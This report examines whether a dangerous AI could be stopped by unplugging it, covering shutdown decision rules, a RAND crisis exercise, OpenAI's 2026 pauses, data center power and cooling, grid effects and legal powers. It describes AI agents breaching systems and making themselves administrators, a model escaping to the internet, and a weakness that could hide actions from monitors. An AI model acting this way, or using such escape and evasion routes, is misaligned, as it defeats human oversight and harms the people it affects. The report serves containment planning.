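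The probability is also open to dispute. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there is no comparable record of AI emergencies. If one expert puts p at 0.1 percent and another at 2 percent, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither expert can easily prove the other wrong. A manager who would rather not stop can then cite the first expert's estimate.

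The person deciding may also bear most of the cost of a shutdown but little of the loss from a disaster. If a company would pay the full $5 billion for a shutdown but in a disaster could lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, its threshold is 5 / (0.5 × 100), or 10 percent, which is 20 times the threshold for society as a whole. Michael Vermeer worries about companies that face no liability for failing to shut an AI down. That is an extreme version of the same problem, since a company with nothing to lose in the disaster would never find the shutdown worthwhile.

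### When a government has to decide

A government would usually know less than the company that runs the model. Vermeer and other RAND researchers explored this problem in a two-hour exercise, which they ran four times starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president on a fictional crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

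In the first round, a huge cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

The four groups had 50 places. Current or former US officials, seven of whom had held senior posts, filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts.

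The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. An attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response, perhaps including moves to preempt China in the Taiwan Strait. Rogue AI agents would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The players thought it would be very hard to do both, so a wrong guess in the first round could have made the right response in the second much harder. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, they also wanted to understand the agents' goals and find a way to communicate with them.

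Before they knew who the attacker was, players were willing to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolate data centers that might be compromised, since these measures made sense whoever was to blame. This is encouraging for anyone relying on unplugging, because a partial shutdown doesn't have to wait until the attacker is identified.

But the players in all four runs doubted that the United States could carry out a widespread shutdown of networked machines. They did not know which systems were most at risk or what to disconnect first. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. The country also had no detailed plan for doing this.

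Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI at that stage. Their view is weak evidence about the odds in a real crisis, because the designers had written a scenario in which the agents had already spread worldwide. The lack of a plan is better evidence, because the designers did not invent it. The exercise also made attribution easy by giving it to the players as a confirmed fact after a week. OpenAI needed nine days to establish the link between its own agents and Hugging Face, even with its own logs to search.

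### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, US officials had to work out whether a real string of failures was an attack. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide. JPMorgan Chase's online banking went down on 16 November, and a day later Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the National Security Agency's classified internal network had problems. More than 18,000 flights were canceled, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), and some people in the US and Britain bought up generators and emergency supplies.

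Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on 16 November that he was "98%" certain there was no cyberattack, because nobody had claimed responsibility and officials saw no suspicious network traffic (Hindustan Times, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages*, 2026). The failures at Apple and the NSA came the next day. On 18 November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate outages tied to maintenance and technical changes (The Vanguard USA, *DNI Clayton*, 2026).

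The officials were probably right, but they ruled out an attack before they could explain all the failures. Four days after the flights stopped, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause was still unclear. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how anyone could rule out a cyberattack without knowing the cause. This is sometimes possible, just as a doctor can rule out a heart attack before finding the cause of a patient's chest pain. But Mullin's two signs are weak tests for rogue AI. An AI system may have no reason to claim responsibility, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their commands through ordinary public web services.

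Mullin's figure also shows how awkward the decision rule would be to apply. Being 98 percent certain leaves a 2 percent chance of an attack, four times the threshold in the example, yet nobody seriously thinks he should have ordered AI companies to shut down. He was speaking loosely on television, and most of that 2 percent would be human hackers, whom an AI shutdown might barely slow. If only a tenth of it were rogue AI, p would be 0.2 percent and the rule would be to leave the machines on. The decision would then depend on two guesses, the chance of an attack and the share of that chance due to rogue AI, both made during a week of public alarm.

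AI may have contributed to the outages without going rogue. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said AI was finding so many security flaws that companies and agencies were under pressure to repair them at once, which strained older systems. Mullin also relayed a technology expert's view that AI was the likely cause, but insisted the incidents were unrelated. If Warner is right, switching off the AI would not have got the planes flying again and might have left some flaws undiscovered.

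### When OpenAI stopped its own work

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), its post of 20 July, says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed. After OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could execute code. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI later wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

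In August, the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to a statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, while the company trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' capabilities were outstripping progress on safety.

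The next pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training and internal use on 1 October.

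By contrast, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, said in mid-August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the claim in *If Anyone Builds It* that companies find excuses to keep their most capable models running. The company chose safety over speed more than once, stopping valuable work while it was preparing to go public and while Anthropic was saying it didn't need to stop its own best models. No law seems to have required the pauses.

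A sceptic can reply that OpenAI stopped only what cost it little to stop. It interrupted research, tests and training but kept serving customers. The company says the July incident did not affect the availability of its products, even though GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sold, had taken part in the attack with its safeguards reduced. There was a reasonable case for leaving the commercial version on. The tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold in later tests that used ChatGPT's instructions and controlling program. Even so, nobody has yet seen a leading company withdraw a profitable product during an emergency.

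The timing also supports the sceptic. OpenAI's main pauses came after an escape, and the September escape came after work in August to prevent escapes. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

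OpenAI's behavior fits the decision rule fairly well, because it stopped work when C was small and the danger had just become obvious. Stopping at that point would be enough for many incidents, if staff can still carry out the order. They could on 19 July, and OpenAI's report describes no resistance from the agents when responders ended the runs. But the responders relied on software controls in a network where agents had already made themselves administrators. If staff could no longer trust those controls, they would have to go to the machines and cut the power.

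## How an AI data center is powered and how one is shut down

Most data centers have backup power, so staff have to disconnect more than the grid to turn the machines off. They can use several methods, which differ in speed and in how much damage they cause.

The largest AI sites now use about as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the biggest, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Epoch usually adds another 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other equipment at peak. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

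### From the transmission line to the chip

Electricity passes through several stages on its way to a chip, and some of them can keep the chip running when the supply before them fails.

| Equipment | Normal job | When the supply before it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Lowers the voltage of the transmission line | The site loses that feed, but many sites have a second |
| Switchgear | Routes electricity through large breakers | Switches the site to another feed or to generators |
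| Generators | Stand idle | Start automatically, usually within a minute or so |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Keeps batteries charged and smooths the supply | Takes over at once, typically for a few minutes |
| Distribution units | Divide the supply among rows of racks | Pass on whatever the batteries or generators provide |
| Rack | Holds the servers and converts the supply to low-voltage direct current | Stored charge lasts a fraction of a second, or longer if the rack has batteries |

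The batteries only need to last until the generators start. In October 2025 a Barcelona data center had a problem with its utility supply and switched to generators automatically. The hosting company, ITLDC, reported on its status page that the site had more than 30 hours of fuel and that customers were unaffected (*Utility Power Disturbance*, 2025). If someone had cut the grid connection to stop those computers, the generators would have kept them running for more than a day.

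Even unplugging a power cord may not turn a server off. Servers in a conventional data hall often have two cords from separate supplies, so that either one can keep them running.

### Backup for a one-gigawatt site

Suppose a site draws one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, including its cooling. Full backup would require the following:

- Five minutes on batteries: 1,000 MW × 5/60 hours ≈ 83 megawatt-hours.
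- Twenty-four hours on generators: 1 GW × 24 hours = 24 gigawatt-hours. At roughly 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, that is about 6.5 million liters, or some 200 road tankers.

The site would also need hundreds of generators. By the end of 2025, Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 of them for data centers, with a total capacity of 27 GW, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. They average about 2.6 MW each, so a one-gigawatt site would need nearly 400. Some data centers store enough diesel to run their generators for 96 hours, which would take 26 million liters at this site.

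Not every AI company pays for full backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that its Fairwater site near Atlanta has no on-site generation, UPS or dual power cords for its AI chips. The company saved money on these by choosing a location with a very reliable grid connection. It expects 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The site is large, with about 321 MW for its computers, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

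This makes sense for training, because a training run saves its progress at intervals and can resume from the last save, whereas a bank's payment system has to keep running. The simple version of the objection is therefore close to correct at Fairwater Atlanta, where the AI chips should stop almost immediately if the utility supply stops. Storage and network equipment may still have backup, since Microsoft's statement covers only the chips. Few companies publish such details, so it is hard to tell how many have made the same choice at other AI sites.

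Backup power also takes human work. Hurley (2026) reports in *How data center pros handle a snow day* that technicians in North Carolina slept at their data center during a January 2026 snowstorm and inspected its equipment every hour. When the diesel in a fuel line began to thicken in the cold, they had to restart a generator to get the fuel flowing. If its staff walked out, a data center might run for a day or two on stored fuel, but nobody would be there to refill the tanks or repair a pump.

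### Sites with their own power plants

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is powered in nearly the opposite way to Fairwater Atlanta. Its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), runs it on gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. By June 2026 the site could supply its computers with about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). It also has a large battery plant beside the building. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted nearly 60 turbines at Colossus 2 and its older neighbor, Colossus 1, with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW. Only Colossus 1 has a firm grid supply, according to the newsletter Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

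The local utility therefore probably could not stop Colossus 2 by disconnecting it. SpaceXAI could stop it by shutting down the turbines or opening the breakers between them and the computers, as long as it also disconnected the batteries. On-site generation makes little difference to a company that wants to shut down its own site, but it removes one way for a government or utility to shut the site down from outside.

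Colossus 2's power supply is still unusual. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries, wrote that every major AI cluster apart from Elon Musk's ran on grid power. Data centers with their own main power supply are becoming more common, and Cleanview expects their total capacity to reach between 2.8 and 3.2 GW by the end of 2026. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports on 12 such projects with an announced capacity of 10.6 GW, though some may never open. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline meant to supply one of them, a 2.5 GW campus for Oracle.

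These sites can have backup power too. When a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, it ran on diesel generators.

### Six ways to stop one site

A cautious operator would start with the least damaging method and move to a more damaging one only if that failed. The times below combine measurements from accidents with rough estimates and start when somebody gives the order.

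| Method | Who can do it | Time to take effect | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | The developer or cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Users lose the service, but jobs already running may continue |
| End the jobs | Staff who manage the computing cluster | Minutes | Work since the last save |
| Shut servers down in order | Cloud and site staff | About an hour | All services on those servers, for hours |
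| Open the breakers | Site electricians | Seconds if they also disconnect backup, minutes if batteries take over | Unsaved work, possibly damaged data, other tenants' services |
| Emergency power-off | Authorized staff or firefighters in the room | Seconds | The same, plus a greater risk of equipment faults |
| Stop the cooling | Building staff | Minutes to hours | The same, plus possible heat damage |

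The first three methods rely on software, as OpenAI's responders did on 19 July. The last three are for cases where staff can no longer trust the software.

An emergency power-off control disconnects a whole computer room, including its batteries, mainly to protect people during a fire. The US National Electrical Code does not require one in every data center. Article 645 of the code allows more flexible wiring in a computer room that meets certain conditions, including a way to disconnect both the computers and the ventilation. Authorized staff and firefighters must be able to reach the disconnect controls easily. Rooms that follow the ordinary wiring rules do not need these controls. Some critical facilities can also do without a remote button if they have an approved procedure for cutting the power and qualified staff present at all times.

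Operators have good reason to avoid emergency power-off buttons, because pressing one by mistake shuts down every customer's machines in the room. A large campus is therefore unlikely to have a single button for the whole site. It may have one for each room, or none, with staff opening breakers in sequence. Staff would also want to warn the grid operator, since suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand can disturb the supply to everyone else.

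### What happened when the power failed in London

Google lost power at one of its London data centers on 20 October 2026, and Google Cloud (2026) published a detailed timeline. The accident shows what a power cut does to a working cloud site.

The site had two main feeds and a standby connection. Staff had disconnected one main feed for repairs when an underground cable fault cut off the other at 6:53 a.m. The generators should have started, but the automatic controller still detected voltage on the disconnected feed, so it did not signal them to start. The batteries lasted as long as designed, and the computers lost power at 7:00.

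Staff first tried to switch to the standby connection through the controller, which blocked the command because it had registered a healthy supply. They got the standby supply connected at 7:54, and the computer halls had verified power by 8:20. Most services didn't return until 1:08 p.m., because the sudden loss of power had interrupted storage devices, and engineers had to check and repair the data before letting customers back in. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* lists Revolut, several other banks and the video system for remote court hearings among the services affected.

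The cloud's automatic response to the outage is a problem for anyone trying to stop a rogue AI. Nine minutes after the halls lost power, Google's systems and customers' applications began moving work to other data centers in the region. One data-processing service was sending new jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Customers pay for this, but it means that cutting the power to one building could cause the cloud to restart the AI in another. If they have time, staff should revoke the system's permissions and cancel its jobs before they open the breakers.

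A very large AI job would be harder to move. In London, some transfers failed because neighboring data centers lacked enough spare capacity, and a training run that fills an entire site needs far more capacity than an ordinary business application.

Servers can also restart by themselves when power returns. In February 2026 a short circuit briefly cut power to some servers at Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. According to Nebius' *Incident post mortem analysis eu north 1 service disruption*, the affected servers rebooted within four minutes. Whoever cuts the power to an AI system has to keep it off or make sure the AI's jobs do not restart with the servers.

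### How quickly heat stops the machines

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a data center without cooling eventually shuts itself down. In July 2026 a brief voltage drop stopped the cooling in part of a data center in the Netherlands that hosted Google services. Power failed in one row of equipment too. Google Cloud (2026) records the sequence in local Pacific time:

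- 16:24: the cooling pumps stop.
- 17:09: the first customers lose their connections.
- 17:32: six storage clusters have shut down automatically because of the heat.
- 18:29: the hall reaches 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines.
- 19:00: engineers begin shutting down servers and network devices in one of the affected services.
- 19:55: every device that they can still reach in that service is off.
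- 21:05: the cooling has fully recovered.

The orderly shutdown took 55 minutes, though only for devices that still responded. Customers had problems for 14 hours and 55 minutes in all.

Amazon had a longer cooling failure in northern Virginia in May 2026. Its servers shut down automatically above a temperature limit to protect the hardware, according to company status messages copied by the monitoring site Pingoru in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The company took 21 and a half hours to restore normal cooling. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had trouble for about seven of those hours, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*.

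Densely packed AI chips should heat up much faster than the Dutch hall. Microsoft reports about 140 kilowatts per rack at its Fairwater sites. Suppose a rack and the liquid in it weigh 1.5 tonnes and need 0.5 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by 1°C. Warming the whole rack by one degree then takes 750 kilojoules, or about 5.4 seconds at 140 kilowatts. Without cooling, the rack would warm by about 11 degrees a minute and by 50 degrees in about four and a half minutes. The chips would get hot sooner, because they are small and the heat starts there.

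This is a rough estimate. Cooling liquid elsewhere in the pipes would slow the warming if the pumps still worked, and the chips would reduce their speed or switch off before reaching the average temperature in the example. Still, stopping the cooling could halt a dense AI site in minutes, while the Dutch hall took hours. It is a poor way to shut down a site deliberately, because different machines fail at different times and the network equipment that staff need for an orderly shutdown may be among the first to fail.

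### The fire in Daejeon

The worst recent accident of this kind happened at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. On the evening of 26 September 2025, contractors were moving old lithium-ion batteries from the UPS when one went into thermal runaway, meaning it generated heat faster than it could lose it. Firefighters needed 10 hours to contain the fire and nearly 22 to put it out (The Korea Times, 2025).

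The fire stopped 647 government systems but directly damaged only 96 of them. Officials switched off the other 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Administrative System Recovery Rate at 7.3%*. About 60 hours after the fire started, only 47 systems were running again. Staff had to remove the burned batteries and restore the air conditioning before they could restart much of the equipment, even on floors the fire had not reached.

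By mid-November the government had restored 696 systems. It restored the last of the affected systems, which it now counted as 709, on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* describes disruption to the post, mobile identity cards and the national booking system for cremations. An online drive where civil servants kept their work had no backup, and its contents were permanently lost.

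| Accident | Computers stopped | Power or cooling returned | Services returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, power failure | After 7 minutes | After about 1 to 1.5 hours | Mostly after 6 hours |
| Netherlands, cooling failure | In stages over about 3.5 hours | After 4 hours 41 minutes | Fully after about 15 hours |
| Virginia, cooling failure | Automatically as they overheated | After 21.5 hours | Mostly within about 28 hours |
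| Daejeon, battery fire | Partly by fire, mostly by order | Cooling after 33 hours | Fully after 95 days |

In all four cases, the services took much longer to restore than to fail. The delay is expensive for customers, but useful for containing an AI system because it gives investigators time to examine the machines before anyone restarts them. A planned shutdown would probably be less disruptive than the one in Daejeon, where staff had to deal with a burned building and missing backups. The London figures are a better guide to what happens when someone cuts the power and leaves the equipment intact.

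### If the staff cooperate

The objection that a dangerous AI can simply be unplugged is largely correct if the AI runs at one known site and the staff there cooperate. They can disconnect the site from the grid, keep the generators from starting and isolate the batteries, and the computers will stop within minutes.

Staff may not need the building's control software to shut a data center down. In the Netherlands, workers restarted the cooling pumps by switching them from automatic to manual control. In London, staff restored power even though the automatic controller had blocked their first attempt. Both teams were turning equipment on, but manual controls can also help people turn it off. However, the London team needed an hour, and a rogue AI could do a lot in that time.

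Practice would make a shutdown faster. Since the London outage, Google has had staff there rehearse twice per shift how to restore power before the batteries run out. To be able to stop a dangerous system quickly, a company would need similar drills for cutting every source of power, and would need to decide in advance who may give the order.

Shutting down one site can cost little compared with the damage it might prevent. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If that much computing rents for $2 per chip per hour, a full day of downtime costs about $53 million. If a one-day shutdown would avert half of a $20 billion disaster, it would be worth ordering when the chance of a real emergency was above 53 million / (0.5 × 20 billion), or about 0.5 percent. This calculation leaves out losses to customers, which include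 Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Even if those losses made the shutdown ten times as expensive, the threshold would be about 5 percent.

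## Shutting down many data centers at once and what the grid does

A model that runs at several sites keeps running until people stop all of them, and those sites may belong to different companies in different states and countries. Shutting down many data centers together can also cut power to homes and hospitals. If too much demand disappears at once, power plants can trip, meaning they disconnect automatically to protect themselves.

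### How many sites an order would have to reach

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 GW and roughly 1.5 percent of global electricity consumption. The United States accounted for about 45 percent (21 GW), China for a quarter and Europe for 15 percent. These figures include ordinary data centers that store email and run websites, and the total has grown since. AI computing is more concentrated. About three quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States, although the dataset covered at most a fifth of the world total.

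In the United States, data centers used to cluster in Northern Virginia, California and Hillsboro, Oregon. Bobby Hollis of the developer STACK Infrastructure says that AI made the market national because the older clusters could not connect such large sites quickly enough (Broadband Breakfast, *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand*, 2026). Texas is now one of the biggest locations. Its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), included about 20 GW of large loads, which it defines as sites that can draw at least 75 MW from the grid, in a May 2026 study (Cheng, *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, 2026). The 20 GW includes planned sites and cryptocurrency mines, and many of the sites do not yet use all the power they have approval for.

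A single developer's models can run in data centers owned by several companies. Anthropic's models run at the Amazon campus in Indiana, and Anthropic is also a customer of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the same models through their clouds, including from data centers in Europe and Asia. An order to Anthropic could end its own use of these machines in minutes, but cutting the power as well would require the cooperation of several data center owners.

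Officials would also need the data centers' addresses, which grid operators are still compiling. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., got federal approval only on 9 October 2026 for a registry of users that draw 50 MW or more. The registry will record each site's location and power supply, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. It will not list the AI models each site runs, so officials would have to get that information from the companies.

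### What happens when demand vanishes

A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. American grids run on alternating current that completes 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and the large generators turn in step with it. When a big customer suddenly stops drawing power, the turbines briefly receive more energy than the grid takes from them, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power.

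Automatic controls then reduce the plants' output. If the frequency or voltage still moves too far from normal, it can damage equipment, and generators and other customers disconnect to avoid that damage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that such disconnections can cascade. If too many generators trip, a surplus of power can turn into a shortage.

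A simple formula gives the approximate size of the frequency change:

frequency change ≈ lost load ÷ the grid's frequency response

A grid's frequency response is the number of megawatts it takes to move the frequency by a given amount, usually 0.1 Hz. The *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis* from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, gives 2025 averages of 1,043 MW per 0.1 Hz in the first few seconds and 2,127 MW per 0.1 Hz once power plants had responded. If Texas lost 3,200 MW of load, the frequency would first rise by 3,200 ÷ 1,043 × 0.1, or about 0.31 Hz, and then settle about 0.15 Hz above normal.

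These averages appear to come from cases in which power plants failed and the frequency fell. They are only a rough guide to a sudden loss of demand, because plants must then reduce their output, and those already running at their minimum cannot. One event suggests that the frequency could rise more than the averages imply. On 7 December 2022, faults on power lines near Odessa, Texas, caused about 1,600 MW of load to drop off the grid, much of it at oil and gas facilities. The frequency reached 60.235 Hz and took 12 and a half minutes to return to normal, and two generators tripped (Conto, 2025, *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs*). That is a rise of 0.1 Hz for every 680 MW or so of lost load.

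| Load lost at once in Texas | First peak, 2025 average response | First peak, response as in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 60.10 Hz | 60.15 Hz |
| 3,200 MW | 60.31 Hz | 60.47 Hz |
| 6,000 MW | 60.58 Hz | 60.88 Hz |

The last row is the least reliable, since the formula assumes that the plants can keep reducing their output in proportion.

ERCOT has set its own limit on how much load the Texas grid can safely lose at once. ERCOT (2025) put it at 2,600 MW. By June 2026 the limit was 3,200 MW, and ERCOT was proposing to write that figure into its planning rules (Huang, 2026, *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*). For the original analysis, ERCOT's engineers searched past records for the moment when power plants had the least room to reduce output, and chose 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024 (ERCOT, 2025, *FAQ*). At most other times the grid could lose more, so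 a daytime shutdown would usually be easier on it than one in the middle of the night.

Cheng identified four groups of large sites in Texas that a single fault could disconnect together. Each group would drop between 5,400 and 6,000 MW of demand if all its sites were drawing their full approved power, but none was yet using more than 3,200 MW.

### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

Data centers in Virginia have accidentally disconnected from the grid simultaneously several times. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, reviewed the first large case in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

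At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. But some data centers had controls that counted the dips and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute. About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid. Of that, 1,260 MW left at the same moment and stayed off for hours because people had to reconnect it by hand.

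The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled within about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal, so operators switched off equipment that normally supports it. The frequency rose only a fifth as far as it had in Texas after a similar loss, because Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a much larger grid that covers most of the eastern half of the country.

A second event in February 2025 removed about 1,500 MW by PJM's count, or 1,800 MW by NERC's, which Utility Dive reports. The largest came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 MW of data center load switched to backup power. The drop in power flow raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of data centers to disconnect from the grid. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators restored the balance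 within nine minutes by telling power plants to produce less.

These accidents are fairly good news for anyone who wants to unplug AI. The eastern grid suddenly lost nearly 3,800 MW of demand, more than three times what the computers at the largest AI site can draw, without a blackout. The second wave is more worrying because it shows that disconnecting one group of sites can cause others to disconnect.

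However, the computers inside presumably kept running. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes such a transfer in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* as a success from inside the building, where "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction". A shutdown order therefore has to reach the staff at each site as well as the utility.

NERC is concerned that these events will grow. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the drops happen within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to react. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, which it had used only twice before in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. The May alert followed a milder one in September 2025 and listed seven actions for grid companies.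 Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out that the companies face no penalty for ignoring them. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered NERC to propose enforceable standards by the end of 2026.

Most of this work aims to keep data centers connected during brief faults, but it could also help with a deliberate shutdown. Savalia notes that NERC wants planners to collect each site's backup settings and how fast its demand can rise and fall. An official planning an orderly shutdown would need the same information.

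### Shutting down in stages

Operators can avoid a dangerous surge by removing the load in steps and letting the power plants adjust after each one. To estimate roughly how long this would take, suppose an order covers 40 GW of American data centers, nearly twice their average demand in 2024. This figure is deliberately high, since it includes sites that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose also, as a guess, that 25 GW is in the Eastern Interconnection, 10 GW in Texas and 5 GW in the Western Interconnection.

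A cautious step in the East might be 1,500 MW, an amount that grid has suddenly lost at least twice without serious trouble. In Texas and the West, it might be 1,000 MW, which is less than a third of ERCOT's limit. Fifteen minutes between steps is longer than the grid took to recover in Virginia in 2026 or in Texas in 2022.

| Grid | Load to remove | Step | Number of steps | Time from first step to last |
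|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 25 GW | 1,500 MW | 17 | 4 hours |
| Texas | 10 GW | 1,000 MW | 10 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Western | 5 GW | 1,000 MW | 5 | 1 hour |

The three grids have only weak links to one another, so operators could work on all of them at once and finish in about four hours. If they shut down data centers in steps of 3,000 MW every ten minutes, the East would take 80 minutes, but a mistake would be more dangerous. Power plants could also run out of room to reduce output, and operators would then have to shut some down completely, which could slow the later steps.

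Data centers could make the shutdown much smoother by ending their computing jobs gradually, which would lower demand without anyone opening a breaker. A 25 GW drop spread evenly over four hours is about 100 MW a minute. Staff would then cut power to machines that were already idle.

Four hours is a long time if an AI system is copying itself, but if officials know where the suspect model runs, they can shut down those sites within the first few minutes and leave the rest for later. Even the largest AI site, which needs at most about 1,450 MW including cooling, fits into a single step in the East. Officials could also cut the other sites' network connections until those sites are shut down too.

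The grid is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of delay in a shutdown. After the July 2026 alert, OpenAI needed ten days to find the last running version of its own model. A government would have to contact dozens of sites, persuade their owners and check that each site had shut down. Once the danger had passed, the sites would have to restart in stages too, because a sudden return of demand can disrupt the grid just as a sudden loss can.

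### Who can order a data center off

A company can switch off its own data center without special legal powers. Officials need such powers when the owner refuses, or when they want to act before persuading anyone. Several already exist to protect the grid.

Texas has the most direct law for disconnecting large power users. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to sites of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must let their utility cut them off during load shedding, when a grid operator deliberately disconnects customers to save the rest of the system. Earlier in a power emergency, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, can also order large sites with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their demand. Separately, ERCOT may limit how much power its four risky groups of data centers use. Huang found that new transmission equipment and faster-responding reserves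 would not solve the problem alone, so ERCOT may have to curtail the sites in real time.

Elsewhere, operators rely more on contracts. PJM pays some large customers to reduce demand when supplies are tight. In June 2026 FERC told six regional operators to justify or reform their rules for large users, including service for those willing to cut back on request, and all six have now filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). But even reductions that customers agree to can run into legal trouble. In October FERC rejected a PJM plan that would have let data centers connect without bringing new power supplies if they agreed to be cut off ahead of grid emergencies. FERC found that the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail electricity and appeared to discriminate against large users.

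Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can also order power plants to run during an emergency. An October 2026 order for PJM was the 50th of that year, according to kilovar1959 in *The October Tell*, a blog about the electricity industry. The order also let PJM call on backup generators at large sites as a last resort, though PJM never needed them. Using them would have relieved the grid but kept the computers running on diesel, which would work against anyone trying to stop an AI system.

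None of these powers seems to cover cutting off electricity to a dangerous AI when the grid is healthy. Load shedding under Senate Bill 6 requires a power emergency, and a contract for interruptible service allows interruptions only on the terms the customer accepted. Section 202(c) is broader, since it lists "other causes" among the reasons for an emergency. But it lets the secretary order connections and the generation and delivery of electricity, so a lawyer would have to stretch it to justify disconnecting a customer. If a utility disconnected a paying data center only because officials feared its software, the owner would have a strong case in court.

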